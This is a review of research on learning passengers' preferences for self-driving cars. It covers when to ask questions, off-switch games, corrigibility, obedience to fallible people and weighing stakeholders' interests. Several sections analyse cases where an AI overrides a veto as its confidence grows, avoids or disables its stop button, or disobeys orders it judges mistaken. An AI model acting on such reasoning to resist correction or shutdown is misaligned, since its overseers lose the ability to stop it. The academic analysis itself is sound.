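*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* tested value-of-information questions in a driving simulation. A car on a crowded motorway could move left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The researchers first trained it for many possible sets of preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. During each drive, the software kept a posterior over these sets and considered questions that let the person choose between two actions. It asked the question with the highest value of information if that value exceeded a threshold. In one case, the car was behind a slower vehicle and couldn't move further left, so the software asked whether to slow down or overtake on the right.

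The formula printed in the paper picks the best action separately for each possible set of preferences and then takes the average. That order gives every question a value of zero. The formula is presumably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the usual calculation.

To save computing time, the method assumes that the car will ask no more questions during the drive, which underestimates how well the car can do. It also scores each action as if the person's preferences would be known from then on, which leads to an overestimate. The researchers suggest that these errors may partly cancel out.

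Twenty-two people answered the car's questions through a website. Each completed five drives with each of three methods, in random order and without knowing which was which. One comparison method asked when the software was very unsure how good its best action was, and the other asked at random moments. People rated the methods on a seven-point scale.

| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
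|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at important decision points | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Drove the way I wanted | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
| Average number of questions | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Repeated questions | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

The value-of-information method did significantly better than random questions on all five ratings. It did significantly better than the uncertainty method on only one, which was whether it asked at important points. Most of the uncertainty method's questions were repeats, so simply preventing repeats might have narrowed the gap.

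The study provides good evidence that this method chooses better moments to ask, but little evidence about how often a real passenger would want to be asked. Its participants had nothing to do except answer, and the researchers had told them to express consistent preferences. The researchers also set the threshold to produce a suitable number of questions instead of measuring how much each question bothered people.

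### Interruptions and deadlines

How much a question disrupts a passenger depends on what the passenger is doing. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which people worked at a computer. They worked more slowly, made more errors and felt more anxious when interrupted in the middle of a task than when interrupted at a natural break.

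In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) studied when a driverless car should speak to its passenger. Their 41 participants sat in a virtual-reality passenger seat and watched the road or used a phone. One version of the car announced every event immediately. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or kept quiet, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. People found the selective version more appropriate and much less disruptive, though they trusted both about equally. The car only made announcements, and a question that demands an answer would probably interrupt more. The researchers also fixed the timing for each situation in advance, so the study doesn't show that a car could work out the right moment by itself.

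People also differ in when they find questions disruptive. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots, one participant enjoyed chatting while tidying up and found questions afterwards more disruptive, but others wanted to finish the task first. A car would also have to learn when each person prefers to be asked.

Well-timed requests for help can reduce a person's workload. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a walking robot as it explored an outdoor area. The robot learned to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help. It averaged 10.7 requests per session and explored more ground than a robot that asked whenever it stalled, which averaged 17.0. People reported the highest workload when the robot never asked, because they had to keep checking on it. The robot needed help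 with navigation, so the results are relevant to when to ask, but not to how to learn a person's preferences.

A car also has limited time to wait for an answer. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* assumes that people answer immediately, and acknowledges that this may not work on city streets. The cooking robot built by Ghose and colleagues took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, not counting the time a person needs to reply. Asking can still be worthwhile when answers are slow, if the car has an acceptable default. Suppose the gap in traffic has an even chance of closing before the passenger replies, in which case the car stays behind the lorry. Asking is then worth 3.5 on average, compared with 1 for overtaking without asking, so it is still worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 2.5.

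Asking earlier is better still. A car that detects the lorry 250 metres ahead and is closing at 10 metres per second has 25 seconds to ask the passenger. It could also ask at the start of the trip. If it then met five such lorries, a perfect answer would be worth 30 points instead of 6, provided the passenger's preference stayed the same throughout. But when a van pulls out and the car has half a second to decide how hard to brake, it has no time to ask and must rely on its hard limits and what it has already learned about the passenger.

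## When to obey the passenger

A car that has no time to ask a question may still have time to announce what it is about to do. It can say that it will overtake the lorry, then wait a moment and go ahead unless the passenger objects. If it always accepts the objection, it is deferring to the passenger. Ordinary planning software has a fixed reward function and has already found the trajectory with the highest score, so a veto can only lower that score. Software needs a different kind of objective for accepting a veto to improve its results.

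### The off-switch game

In the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human's reward function determines the robot's reward, but the robot doesn't know what that function is. Researchers now call such games assistance games. To choose an action, the robot needs only the current state of the world and the probabilities it assigns to the human's possible reward functions.

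Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this to a single decision. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth $U$ to the human, who knows $U$, and switching off is worth 0. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

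$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, this becomes

$$\Delta = \min\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\ \ P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\}$$

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the action could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly better.

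In the lorry example, acting means overtaking and switching off means staying behind. As before, overtaking is worth +10 to a hurried passenger (probability 0.7) and −20 to a calm one (0.3), or 1 on average. If the car announces its plan, a hurried passenger lets it go ahead and a calm one stops it, so the average rises by 6 to 7. A perfect answer to a question would produce the same gain, because the veto gives the car the same information.

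Passengers make mistakes, however. Suppose that either type responds wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$, so that a hurried passenger sometimes vetoes and a calm one sometimes stays silent. Waiting is then worth

$$0.7(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 10 - 0.3\,\varepsilon\cdot 20 = 7 - 13\varepsilon$$

Waiting for the passenger's veto is worth more than 1 as long as the passenger's error rate, $\varepsilon$, is below 6/13, or about 0.46. A passenger who is wrong 30% of the time should still have a veto, since waiting is then worth 3.1. If people err less when more is at stake, as in the noisy-rational choice model, waiting is worth 4.4 when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

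### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the car is uncertain. If it knew that the passenger was in a hurry, overtaking would be worth 10 and waiting $10(1-\varepsilon)$, so any chance of a mistaken veto would make waiting the worse choice.

The passenger must also know something the car doesn't, and act on it. Suppose the passenger's response has nothing to do with what they want, and they allow the overtake with some fixed probability $q$. Waiting is then worth $q \times 1$, which is never more than overtaking at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a veto to a lightning strike, which also stops the machine but carries no information about whether the plan was good. When the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that

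$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those interventions were random. The first is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how steeply the human's chance of consenting rises with the value of the action. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes particular shapes for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a complete solution for arbitrary ones, in which the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

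Finally, asking for feedback must not itself lower the score. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results depend on this. If each announcement annoys the passenger enough to lower the score by 2, waiting for a veto behind the lorry is worthwhile only while $\varepsilon$ is below 0.31.

### Deference fades as the car learns

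The same calculation gives a different answer once the car has watched its passenger for a month.

| Probability of "in a hurry" | Overtake without waiting | Wait for a faultless veto | Waiting pays if $\varepsilon$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.002 |

When the car's confidence is 0.99, waiting for a passenger who never errs adds only 0.2 points, and waiting for one who errs 5% of the time is worse than not waiting. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, meaning that once software has learned all it can from a person, that person's veto no longer improves its decisions.

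One reply is that nothing has gone wrong, because a car that really knows what its passenger wants overrules only mistakes, which leaves the passenger better off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences may not know a fact about the world that the person knows, so there is still a reason to have an off switch. For example, a passenger might have noticed that the lorry's load is coming loose.

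A car that wrongly assigns a probability of 0.99 to "in a hurry" behaves the same way as one that is right to do so. Suppose the passenger is calm and vetoes the overtake, and the car assumes that 10% of responses are mistakes. The probability of "in a hurry" falls from 0.99 to 0.92, and overtaking still scores +7.5. A second veto would lower the probability to 0.55 and keep the car behind the lorry, but by then the car may already be in the other lane. A comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI attributes the request to a reluctance to admit to plain tastes.

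Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If engineers make it more unsure than that, it has a stronger incentive to wait but is less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The researchers also point out that their model treats the off switch as the only source of information. A robot with other sources, such as a car with a camera on its passenger's face, might do better to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.

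### How much one "no" can mean

Whether a confident car is correctable also depends on how it interprets the passenger's response. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks remain. One shape needs both at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. That is the only sensible move for the first shape and one of two for the second, so its probabilities are 1 and ½. If the robot started with a probability $b$ for the first shape, its new probability is

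$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When $b$ is below one third, this stays below one half, and the robot puts the last block on top. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would still have finished the second shape. So if the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move by the person will get the right one, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

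The literal robot assumes that people act as if they were alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative assumes that the person chose the move knowing the robot would interpret it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that unmistakable by putting a block on top, so the robot infers that a block at the side must mean the first shape. This robot gets the right answer in one step from any starting probability, if the person is rational enough.

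Something similar can happen behind the lorry. Suppose there is oncoming traffic, and the car assigns a probability of 0.2 to the passenger wanting to stay behind for good and 0.8 to them wanting to overtake in the next long gap. The passenger presses "hold back". Someone happy to overtake later might press the button or do nothing, since the car can't overtake yet anyway. A car that interprets the press literally would therefore raise the probability of "stay behind" only to one third. But a passenger who was happy to overtake later didn't need to press the button, so a car that treats the press as a message would stay behind the lorry.

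The drawback is that people also press buttons by accident, and a car that tries to interpret every press will overreact to some of them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accept that people may not be signalling, but argue that their approach still gives the person more control. This seems a good trade for "hold back", because an unnecessary wait behind a lorry does little harm, but it is a worse trade for "go".

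### When the model is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the true reward function is among the car's candidates and that the software represents it correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the software represents it incorrectly. In the paper's game, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the machine scores an action at +54 when it may be worth −50. The error coincides with a true value of −50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever they order. Adding a stop button doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty reward function makes carrying on look better than stopping.

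Suppose an engineer similarly enters the calm passenger's −20 as +20. Both types of passenger now seem to the software to like overtaking, so it can interpret a veto only as a slip. Either type is equally likely to slip, so the veto doesn't change the software's probabilities, and overtaking still scores 13. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the broader criticism that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. This still helps, because a broad prior tolerates errors that a single formula doesn't, but it doesn't protect against an error shared by every candidate reward function.

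Carey's remedy is to hard-code the stop. The person can then order a modest action worth 1 and press the button if the machine does something else, a plan worth 0.9 on average. This relies on one small module working correctly, whereas the argument from uncertainty relies on the whole prior and reward function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. It requires that the machine never block a shutdown the person wants or cause one they don't want.

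Hard-coding has its own weakness, which is that Carey's faulty machine also scores better by avoiding situations in which the button works. Giving it a large reward for stopping makes it stop when nothing is wrong. Compensating it for exactly the reward it loses when stopped works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its score, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it. A car would have the same problem if its planner scored better by pulling out before the announcement than after it, so engineers should not let the planner control when announcements are made.

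In these games, being switched off is a safe outcome worth 0, but a car that switches off at 110 kilometres per hour is a hazard. Its stop module has to slow the car, change lanes and find somewhere to pull in, which makes it much larger and harder to verify than the small module Carey had in mind.

### Obeying a fallible person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares robots that follow every order with robots that use orders as evidence of what the person wants. If the person sometimes errs and the robot's model is right, a robot that uses orders as evidence does better on average. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. A hurried passenger who mistakenly vetoes one overtake in five loses an average of 2 points per lorry with a strictly obedient car, and would lose nothing with a car that recognised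 the mistakes and overtook anyway.

The model is rarely right, though. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Similarly, a car that weighs only time and roughness would refuse even a first order to avoid the smooth shortcut past the school, because no candidate weighting of the two makes that order the best choice. Adding irrelevant features to the robot's model made it more obedient, and it still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

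One proposal is to give the robot a probation period. It obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the weights it would infer from that order alone would lead it to take the same action. Many mismatches suggest that its model is missing features, so it keeps obeying after the probation period ends. In simulations, this robot did better than one that learned without a probation period when features were missing, and about as well when they weren't. The check works for a robot that uses the weights that best explain the orders, without a prior, because such a robot would obey a first order whenever any weights could justify it. The robot doesn't need to know how error-prone the person is.

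A private owner would give ten orders in a week or two, but a taxi passenger may give only one in a whole trip. On this reasoning, a taxi should always obey its passengers about comfort and speed. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### When the car knows something too

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

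| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks for permission, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average score of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So it can be best for a machine to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what the machine wants.

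If one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely make the decision alone. When each knows something the other doesn't, Garber and colleagues found that, counterintuitively, it can be optimal for the machine to defer less often if the person is given more information, the machine is given less, or the two can exchange a limited message.

A passenger knows whether they are in a hurry, and the car has measured the gap in the oncoming traffic. If the passenger receives everything the car has observed, the car can leave the decision to them. This suggests announcing "overtaking, long gap" instead of just "overtaking", although a passenger can't absorb in two seconds everything the sensors record. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a related case, in which only the human knows the preference and only the AI knows how good its proposal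 is likely to be. The AI decides whether to defer, and the human decides whether to override it.

### Can software play these games?

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games that had few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackled a building task in a world like the video game Minecraft, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. So the number of preferences a passenger could have is no longer an obvious obstacle.

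*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows the person's preference to change every round, which suits a passenger who is late on Monday and relaxed on Sunday. It gives the first efficient learning methods that guarantee that, over many rounds, the car and passenger earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, which most theorists believe are different, turn out to be the same. Progress towards the 63% is slow, since halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, or four times as many if the car and passenger agree on a code beforehand.

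The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm as well, and the assistant to observe the reward after every round, but neither condition holds for passengers. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed in advance, which excludes a passenger whose tastes change in response to how the car drives.

### Stop requests, children and people in the road

Suppose a passenger in the fast lane of a motorway says "stop". The car is unsure what the passenger wants, because the word could mean braking now, pulling in soon or ending the trip, and it is also unsure about the rights of the people in the cars behind. *Vision and Language* (2026) warns that misheard words can change an instruction's meaning. If the passenger errs 5% of the time and the microphone 10%, the combined $\varepsilon$ is 0.14, which would still justify deferring in the lorry example. *Language2Drive* (2026),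 a test of whether driving models follow instructions, requires them to carry out requests that are safe, legal and feasible, and otherwise to respond in an appropriate, safe way. On the motorway, that would mean starting to move towards the hard shoulder at once and telling the passenger so. The car can work out exactly what the passenger meant on the way, because almost every meaning of "stop" calls for the same first few seconds of driving.

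A child alone in the car may not be competent to direct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler on the way to preschool, but that this doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. If a toddler presses buttons at random half the time, waiting behind the lorry is worth 0.5, less than the 1 from going ahead. Milli and colleagues likewise say that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The child's behaviour is still evidence. A six-year-old who says "I feel sick" knows more about that than the car does, so the car should drive more gently, even if the child can't overrule it.

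A passenger's competence depends on the request as much as on the person. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of remote assistance for self-driving cars, notes that passengers could help a stuck car but that children, sick people and drunk people may not make safe decisions. A drunk adult who wants to stay behind the lorry is probably right often enough for the car to obey, but one who asks to take the wheel is not, and a mistake while driving would endanger others.

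Drunkenness can also make it unclear what a passenger wants. Someone who asks to go to another bar tonight may wish tomorrow that the car had taken them home. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume a person has one true utility function, and that being unsure what that function is differs from being unsure whether it exists. When choosing a destination, the car has no good grounds for favoring tomorrow's opinion over tonight's, and a legal request from an adult seems reason enough to go.

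The only mistake a sleeping passenger can make is failing to object. If $\eta$ is the chance of a wrongful veto and $\delta$ the chance of a wrongful silence, waiting is worth $7(1-\eta) - 6\delta$. For a sleeper, $\eta$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 1, so waiting is worth 1, the same as making no announcement, because the chance to veto doesn't reduce the car's uncertainty about what the passenger wants. The software could still mistake the silence for consent. If it assumes that the passenger is awake and errs 10% of the time, one unanswered announcement would raise the probability of "in a hurry" from 0.70 to 0.95, and the car would drive fast all the way home even if the sleeper was in no hurry. The software should not update its probabilities until the passenger wakes up.

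The last case is a frightened passenger who shouts at the car to move while several people stand in front of it. The car knows what the passenger wants, and the passenger may be competent and may know something the car can't detect, such as that one of the people has been threatening the passenger. The uncertainty is about the rights of the people in the road. The off-switch argument can't settle this, because $U$ measures only what the action is worth to the person with the switch. Learning that the passenger values escape at 1,000 instead of 10 raises the score for driving forward, but doesn't make it any more acceptable to the people the car would hit.

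The car therefore has to obey a limit on harming bystanders no matter how sure it is of what its passenger wants, just as it should keep a minimum time to collision even when the passenger is in a hurry. Within that limit, it can still do much of what the passenger is asking for by keeping the doors locked, calling for help, and reversing or turning away if the road behind is clear. It should treat the shout as strong evidence that waiting is bad for the passenger, and leave by the first route where it won't hit anyone.

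## Whose preferences count

A self-driving car's planner determines how much danger the people in front of the car are in, even though they never chose to have anything to do with it. Knox and colleagues say a driving objective should reflect the interests of principals, such as passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers and regulators. It should also reflect those of pedestrians, cyclists, people in nearby cars, local residents and society at large. They expect the right weights for these interests to differ between manufacturers, and even for the same car as it moves between regions with different values and driving cultures. Engineers could write a separate reward function for each setting, or a single one that takes the setting as an input.

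A car learns almost everything it knows about preferences from its principals. Cyclists don't fill in the questionnaire, compare two clips or press "hold back", and the car usually leaves them behind within a minute.

### A cyclist on a narrow road

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) simulates an everyday conflict, adapted from a real case in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist because a double solid line prohibited overtaking. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 kilometres per hour, the speed limit is 30, and the opposite lane is empty. The passenger wants to avoid delay. The cyclist wants plenty of room when the car passes, but doesn't want it to follow for long. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane.

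Three problems are easy to confuse here. One is preference uncertainty, which means the car may not know what each person wants. A particular cyclist may mind a close pass more than having a car wait behind, or the reverse. Evidence can reduce this uncertainty, such as field tests that have found cyclists speed up when a car follows them for a long time.

Even if the car knew what everyone wanted, it would still need a way to weigh their wishes against one another. The cyclist's ranking of ways the car could pass and the passenger's ranking of arrival times don't determine how long the car should delay the passenger to avoid frightening the cyclist.

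People also disagree about whether to weigh one person's safety against another's time at all. On one ethical view, the car should do whatever brings the most total benefit to everyone affected. On another, it is wrong to put a cyclist at extra risk to save someone else a few minutes. Moral uncertainty means not knowing which of these views is right.

Each problem can arise without the others. Someone who is certain that the car should maximise total welfare has no moral uncertainty, but still lacks a common scale for the passenger's and cyclist's welfare. Moral uncertainty can also arise when only one person is affected, as when engineers are unsure whether to follow the carsick passenger's wish to go faster or to protect the passenger's health.

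### Weighing the passenger against the cyclist

The most common method is a weighted sum, like a single passenger's reward function but with people in place of features:

$$S(T) = \sum_i w_i\,S_i(T)$$

Here $S_i(T)$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well trajectory $T$ serves person $i$. Suryana and colleagues compared staying behind the cyclist with overtaking at a small, medium or large gap. When the policymaker, driver and cyclist each had a weight of one third, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored highest.

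Equal weights can still favour one person, because the result also depends on how quickly each person's score falls. A car one metre onto the wrong side of the road still gets 0.82 for legality, while a driver who has waited five seconds beyond the limit of their patience gets only 0.37. With equal weights, those five seconds lower the total more than three times as much as the metre does. The researchers also multiply the total by a "balance" factor, which shrinks as the weights become less equal, so that nobody is ignored. But this factor is the same for every trajectory, so it can't change which one scores highest, except by reducing every score to zero when someone's weight is zero.

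Engineers could also add up everyone's gains and losses in money, the unit that Knox and colleagues suggest. For risks to life, the researchers point to the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to price small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. Suppose overtaking now saves the passenger a minute but adds a one-in-ten-million chance of killing the cyclist, a risk priced at $1.16. The car would wait if the passenger would pay $30 to save an hour, which values the minute at 50 cents, but it would overtake if the passenger would pay $90, which values the minute at $1.50. Cyclists would therefore face more danger from cars carrying richer passengers.

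Another approach is to let the public vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes this for emergencies in which a car can't avoid harming someone and the law doesn't settle what to do. The software asks people to compare pairs of outcomes, learns a set of weights for each voter, and averages the weights. In an emergency, the car picks the option that scores highest under the average. The researchers prove that, under their model of how people choose, many common voting rules would accept the same winner.

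The researchers tested this method on 18 million comparisons made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whom it should spare. The averaged weights picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore lost little, but the test didn't measure whether the individual models were accurate. Each model had 23 features but was based on only about 14 answers from one person. In a simulation with 20 features, even 30 answers per voter led to the correct winner only 74.6% of the time.

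Averaging also gives minorities less than their share of influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group sharing the same weights. If cyclists are 30% of voters and the two groups disagree about half of all possible choices, averaging gives cyclists their way in only 26% of the disputes. If the groups disagree about five choices in six, that falls to 13%. Groups can also exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them, and Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever this settles into a stable pattern of fixed answers, the majority wins every dispute. Letting one randomly chosen voter decide each case would give cyclists their 30% and remove the reason to exaggerate, but nobody on the road could predict what a car would do.

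Fixed legal limits avoid the need for votes or weights, but they can rule out what everyone present wants. If the road stays narrow for miles, a car that never crosses the line to pass annoys both the passenger and the cyclist. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated driving and showed them a similar scene, with a passenger on the way to an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but disagreed about how strictly a car should follow the law. Several considered obeying traffic rules a moral baseline, while others would allow exceptions for safety or fairness.

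Once a rule has exceptions, someone has to decide how long a wait justifies crossing the line, which brings back the problem of weighing. *CARE Drive* (2026) uses the same cyclist to test whether vision-language models respond to how long the car has waited, whether other vehicles are behind it and how close the oncoming traffic is. Even a strict rule leaves much undecided, because a car can legally leave very different amounts of room when it passes a cyclist.

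### Not knowing which ethical view is right

Bhargava and Kim took up this problem for self-driving cars in their 2017 chapter *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty*. The standard book on the general problem is *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord. Philosophers call an option's score under an ethical theory its choiceworthiness, and the probability that the theory is right its credence. The rule that most resembles ordinary planning is to maximise expected choiceworthiness:

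$$\max_a \sum_i C_i\,W_i(a)$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $W_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of action $a$ under it.

Suppose the car is behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking is legal. Its designers are 60% confident that it should maximise total welfare, and 40% confident that nobody may endanger one person for another's convenience.

| | Total welfare (0.6) | No risk for convenience (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness | Variance vote |
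|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close now | 10 | −100 | −34 | 0.00 |
| Wait, then pass wide | 8 | −15 | −1.2 | 0.49 |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.49 |

A car that follows the most probable theory passes close, whatever the other theory implies. This rule is simple but does not account for the stakes. Its result also depends on how the designers count theories. If they split the welfare theory into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each, the other theory becomes the most probable and the car stays behind.

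Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account, and it also keeps the car behind the cyclist. But the −100 and the 10 come from different theories, and there is no fixed way to convert between their scales, just as there is none between the scales of two possible passengers. Dividing the second theory's scores by ten would make the car wait and then pass wide instead.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, therefore treat theories as voters, each with influence in proportion to its credence. Variance voting rescales each theory's scores to the same variance, like the method described earlier for comparing possible passengers, and weights the results by credence:

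$$V(a) = \sum_i C_i\,\frac{W_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores under theory $i$.

In this example, the car waits and then passes wide. That option is nearly the best under the first theory and far from the worst under the second. For a car that must make many decisions, Ecoffet and Lehman set the scale once, using the average variance over all the situations it may face.

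However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result of variance voting. Suppose the planner also considers driving straight at the cyclist, which scores −300 under both theories. This spreads the welfare scores so widely that the differences between the sensible options count for almost nothing, and the car now stays behind. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same flaw in a simulated trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. Adding a "doomsday" option that neither theory favoured changed the software's choice.

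The other method, Nash voting, gives each theory a budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. It didn't have this flaw in the tests. But when there was only one decision, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many lives were at stake, and the software never chose a compromise. The method became somewhat more sensitive to the stakes when a second decision of unknown importance was still to come.

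Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, implies that every deterministic voting rule must sometimes choose an option that every moral theory ranks below another, let irrelevant options affect the result, or let one theory decide everything. Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one rule for all cases. They suggest that designers set the credence in each theory themselves or survey the people affected, so someone must still decide whose moral opinions count.

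### What people say cars should do

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents, run in 2015, about cars that would kill their own passengers if this saved more people on the road.

| Participants | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
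| 451 | Should a car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% said yes |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a relative might be riding with you? (out of 100) | Median of 50 for one that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
| 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for your own |
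| 376 | Should the law require the car to make this sacrifice to save ten people? (out of 100) | Average between 33 and 46, with 95% confidence |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car? (out of 100) | Median of 59 without such a law, 21 with it |

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to drive the self-sacrificing car while they ride in the protective one. A law could solve this, but if it put people off buying self-driving cars that were safer overall, the delay might cause more deaths than the law prevented. The surveys show that the same person can give conflicting answers as a citizen and as a buyer. Learning a person's preferences more accurately wouldn't settle which answer a car should follow.

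These were hypothetical purchases of a product that almost nobody had used, and the researchers warned that opinions might change. The scenarios also left out uncertainty about who would die.

The Moral Machine collected far more answers. Each session presented 13 dilemmas. The characters differed in age, sex, fitness, profession and species, and sometimes crossed the road illegally. In 2018, Awad and colleagues reported that people generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old, but that the strength of these preferences varied between cultures.

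Critics object that real cars hardly ever face such choices. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* adds that a car works from probabilities, while the dilemmas assume it knows exactly what each action will do. Another objection is that a popular answer may be wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Awad called the experiment purely descriptive, although he and two colleagues also helped write the proposal to let its data decide what cars do. Noothigattu and colleagues concluded that their system could make "credible" decisions, but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that they never showed that credible decisions are ethical.

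In its 2017 report, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected the preference for sparing the young that Awad and colleagues found. It prohibited cars from choosing between people by age or other personal features when an accident is unavoidable. The survey answers are good evidence of what the public will accept, which matters to a government writing rules, but a majority's willingness to sacrifice the old does not give an old person a reason to accept being sacrificed.

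### Dividing ordinary risk

Cars divide risk between people all the time, which is a good answer to the complaint that dilemmas are rare. Moving half a metre away from a cyclist may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose a fleet passes cyclists 100 million times a year, and a slightly narrower gap adds a one-in-ten-million risk of death to each pass. About ten more cyclists will die each year, even though no car ever had to choose whom to kill. An expert group advising the European Commission took a similar view in 2020, treating crash dilemmas as extreme cases of risk management. This doesn't give the surveys any more moral authority, and people's answers about deaths that are certain may be a poor guide to how they would divide small risks.

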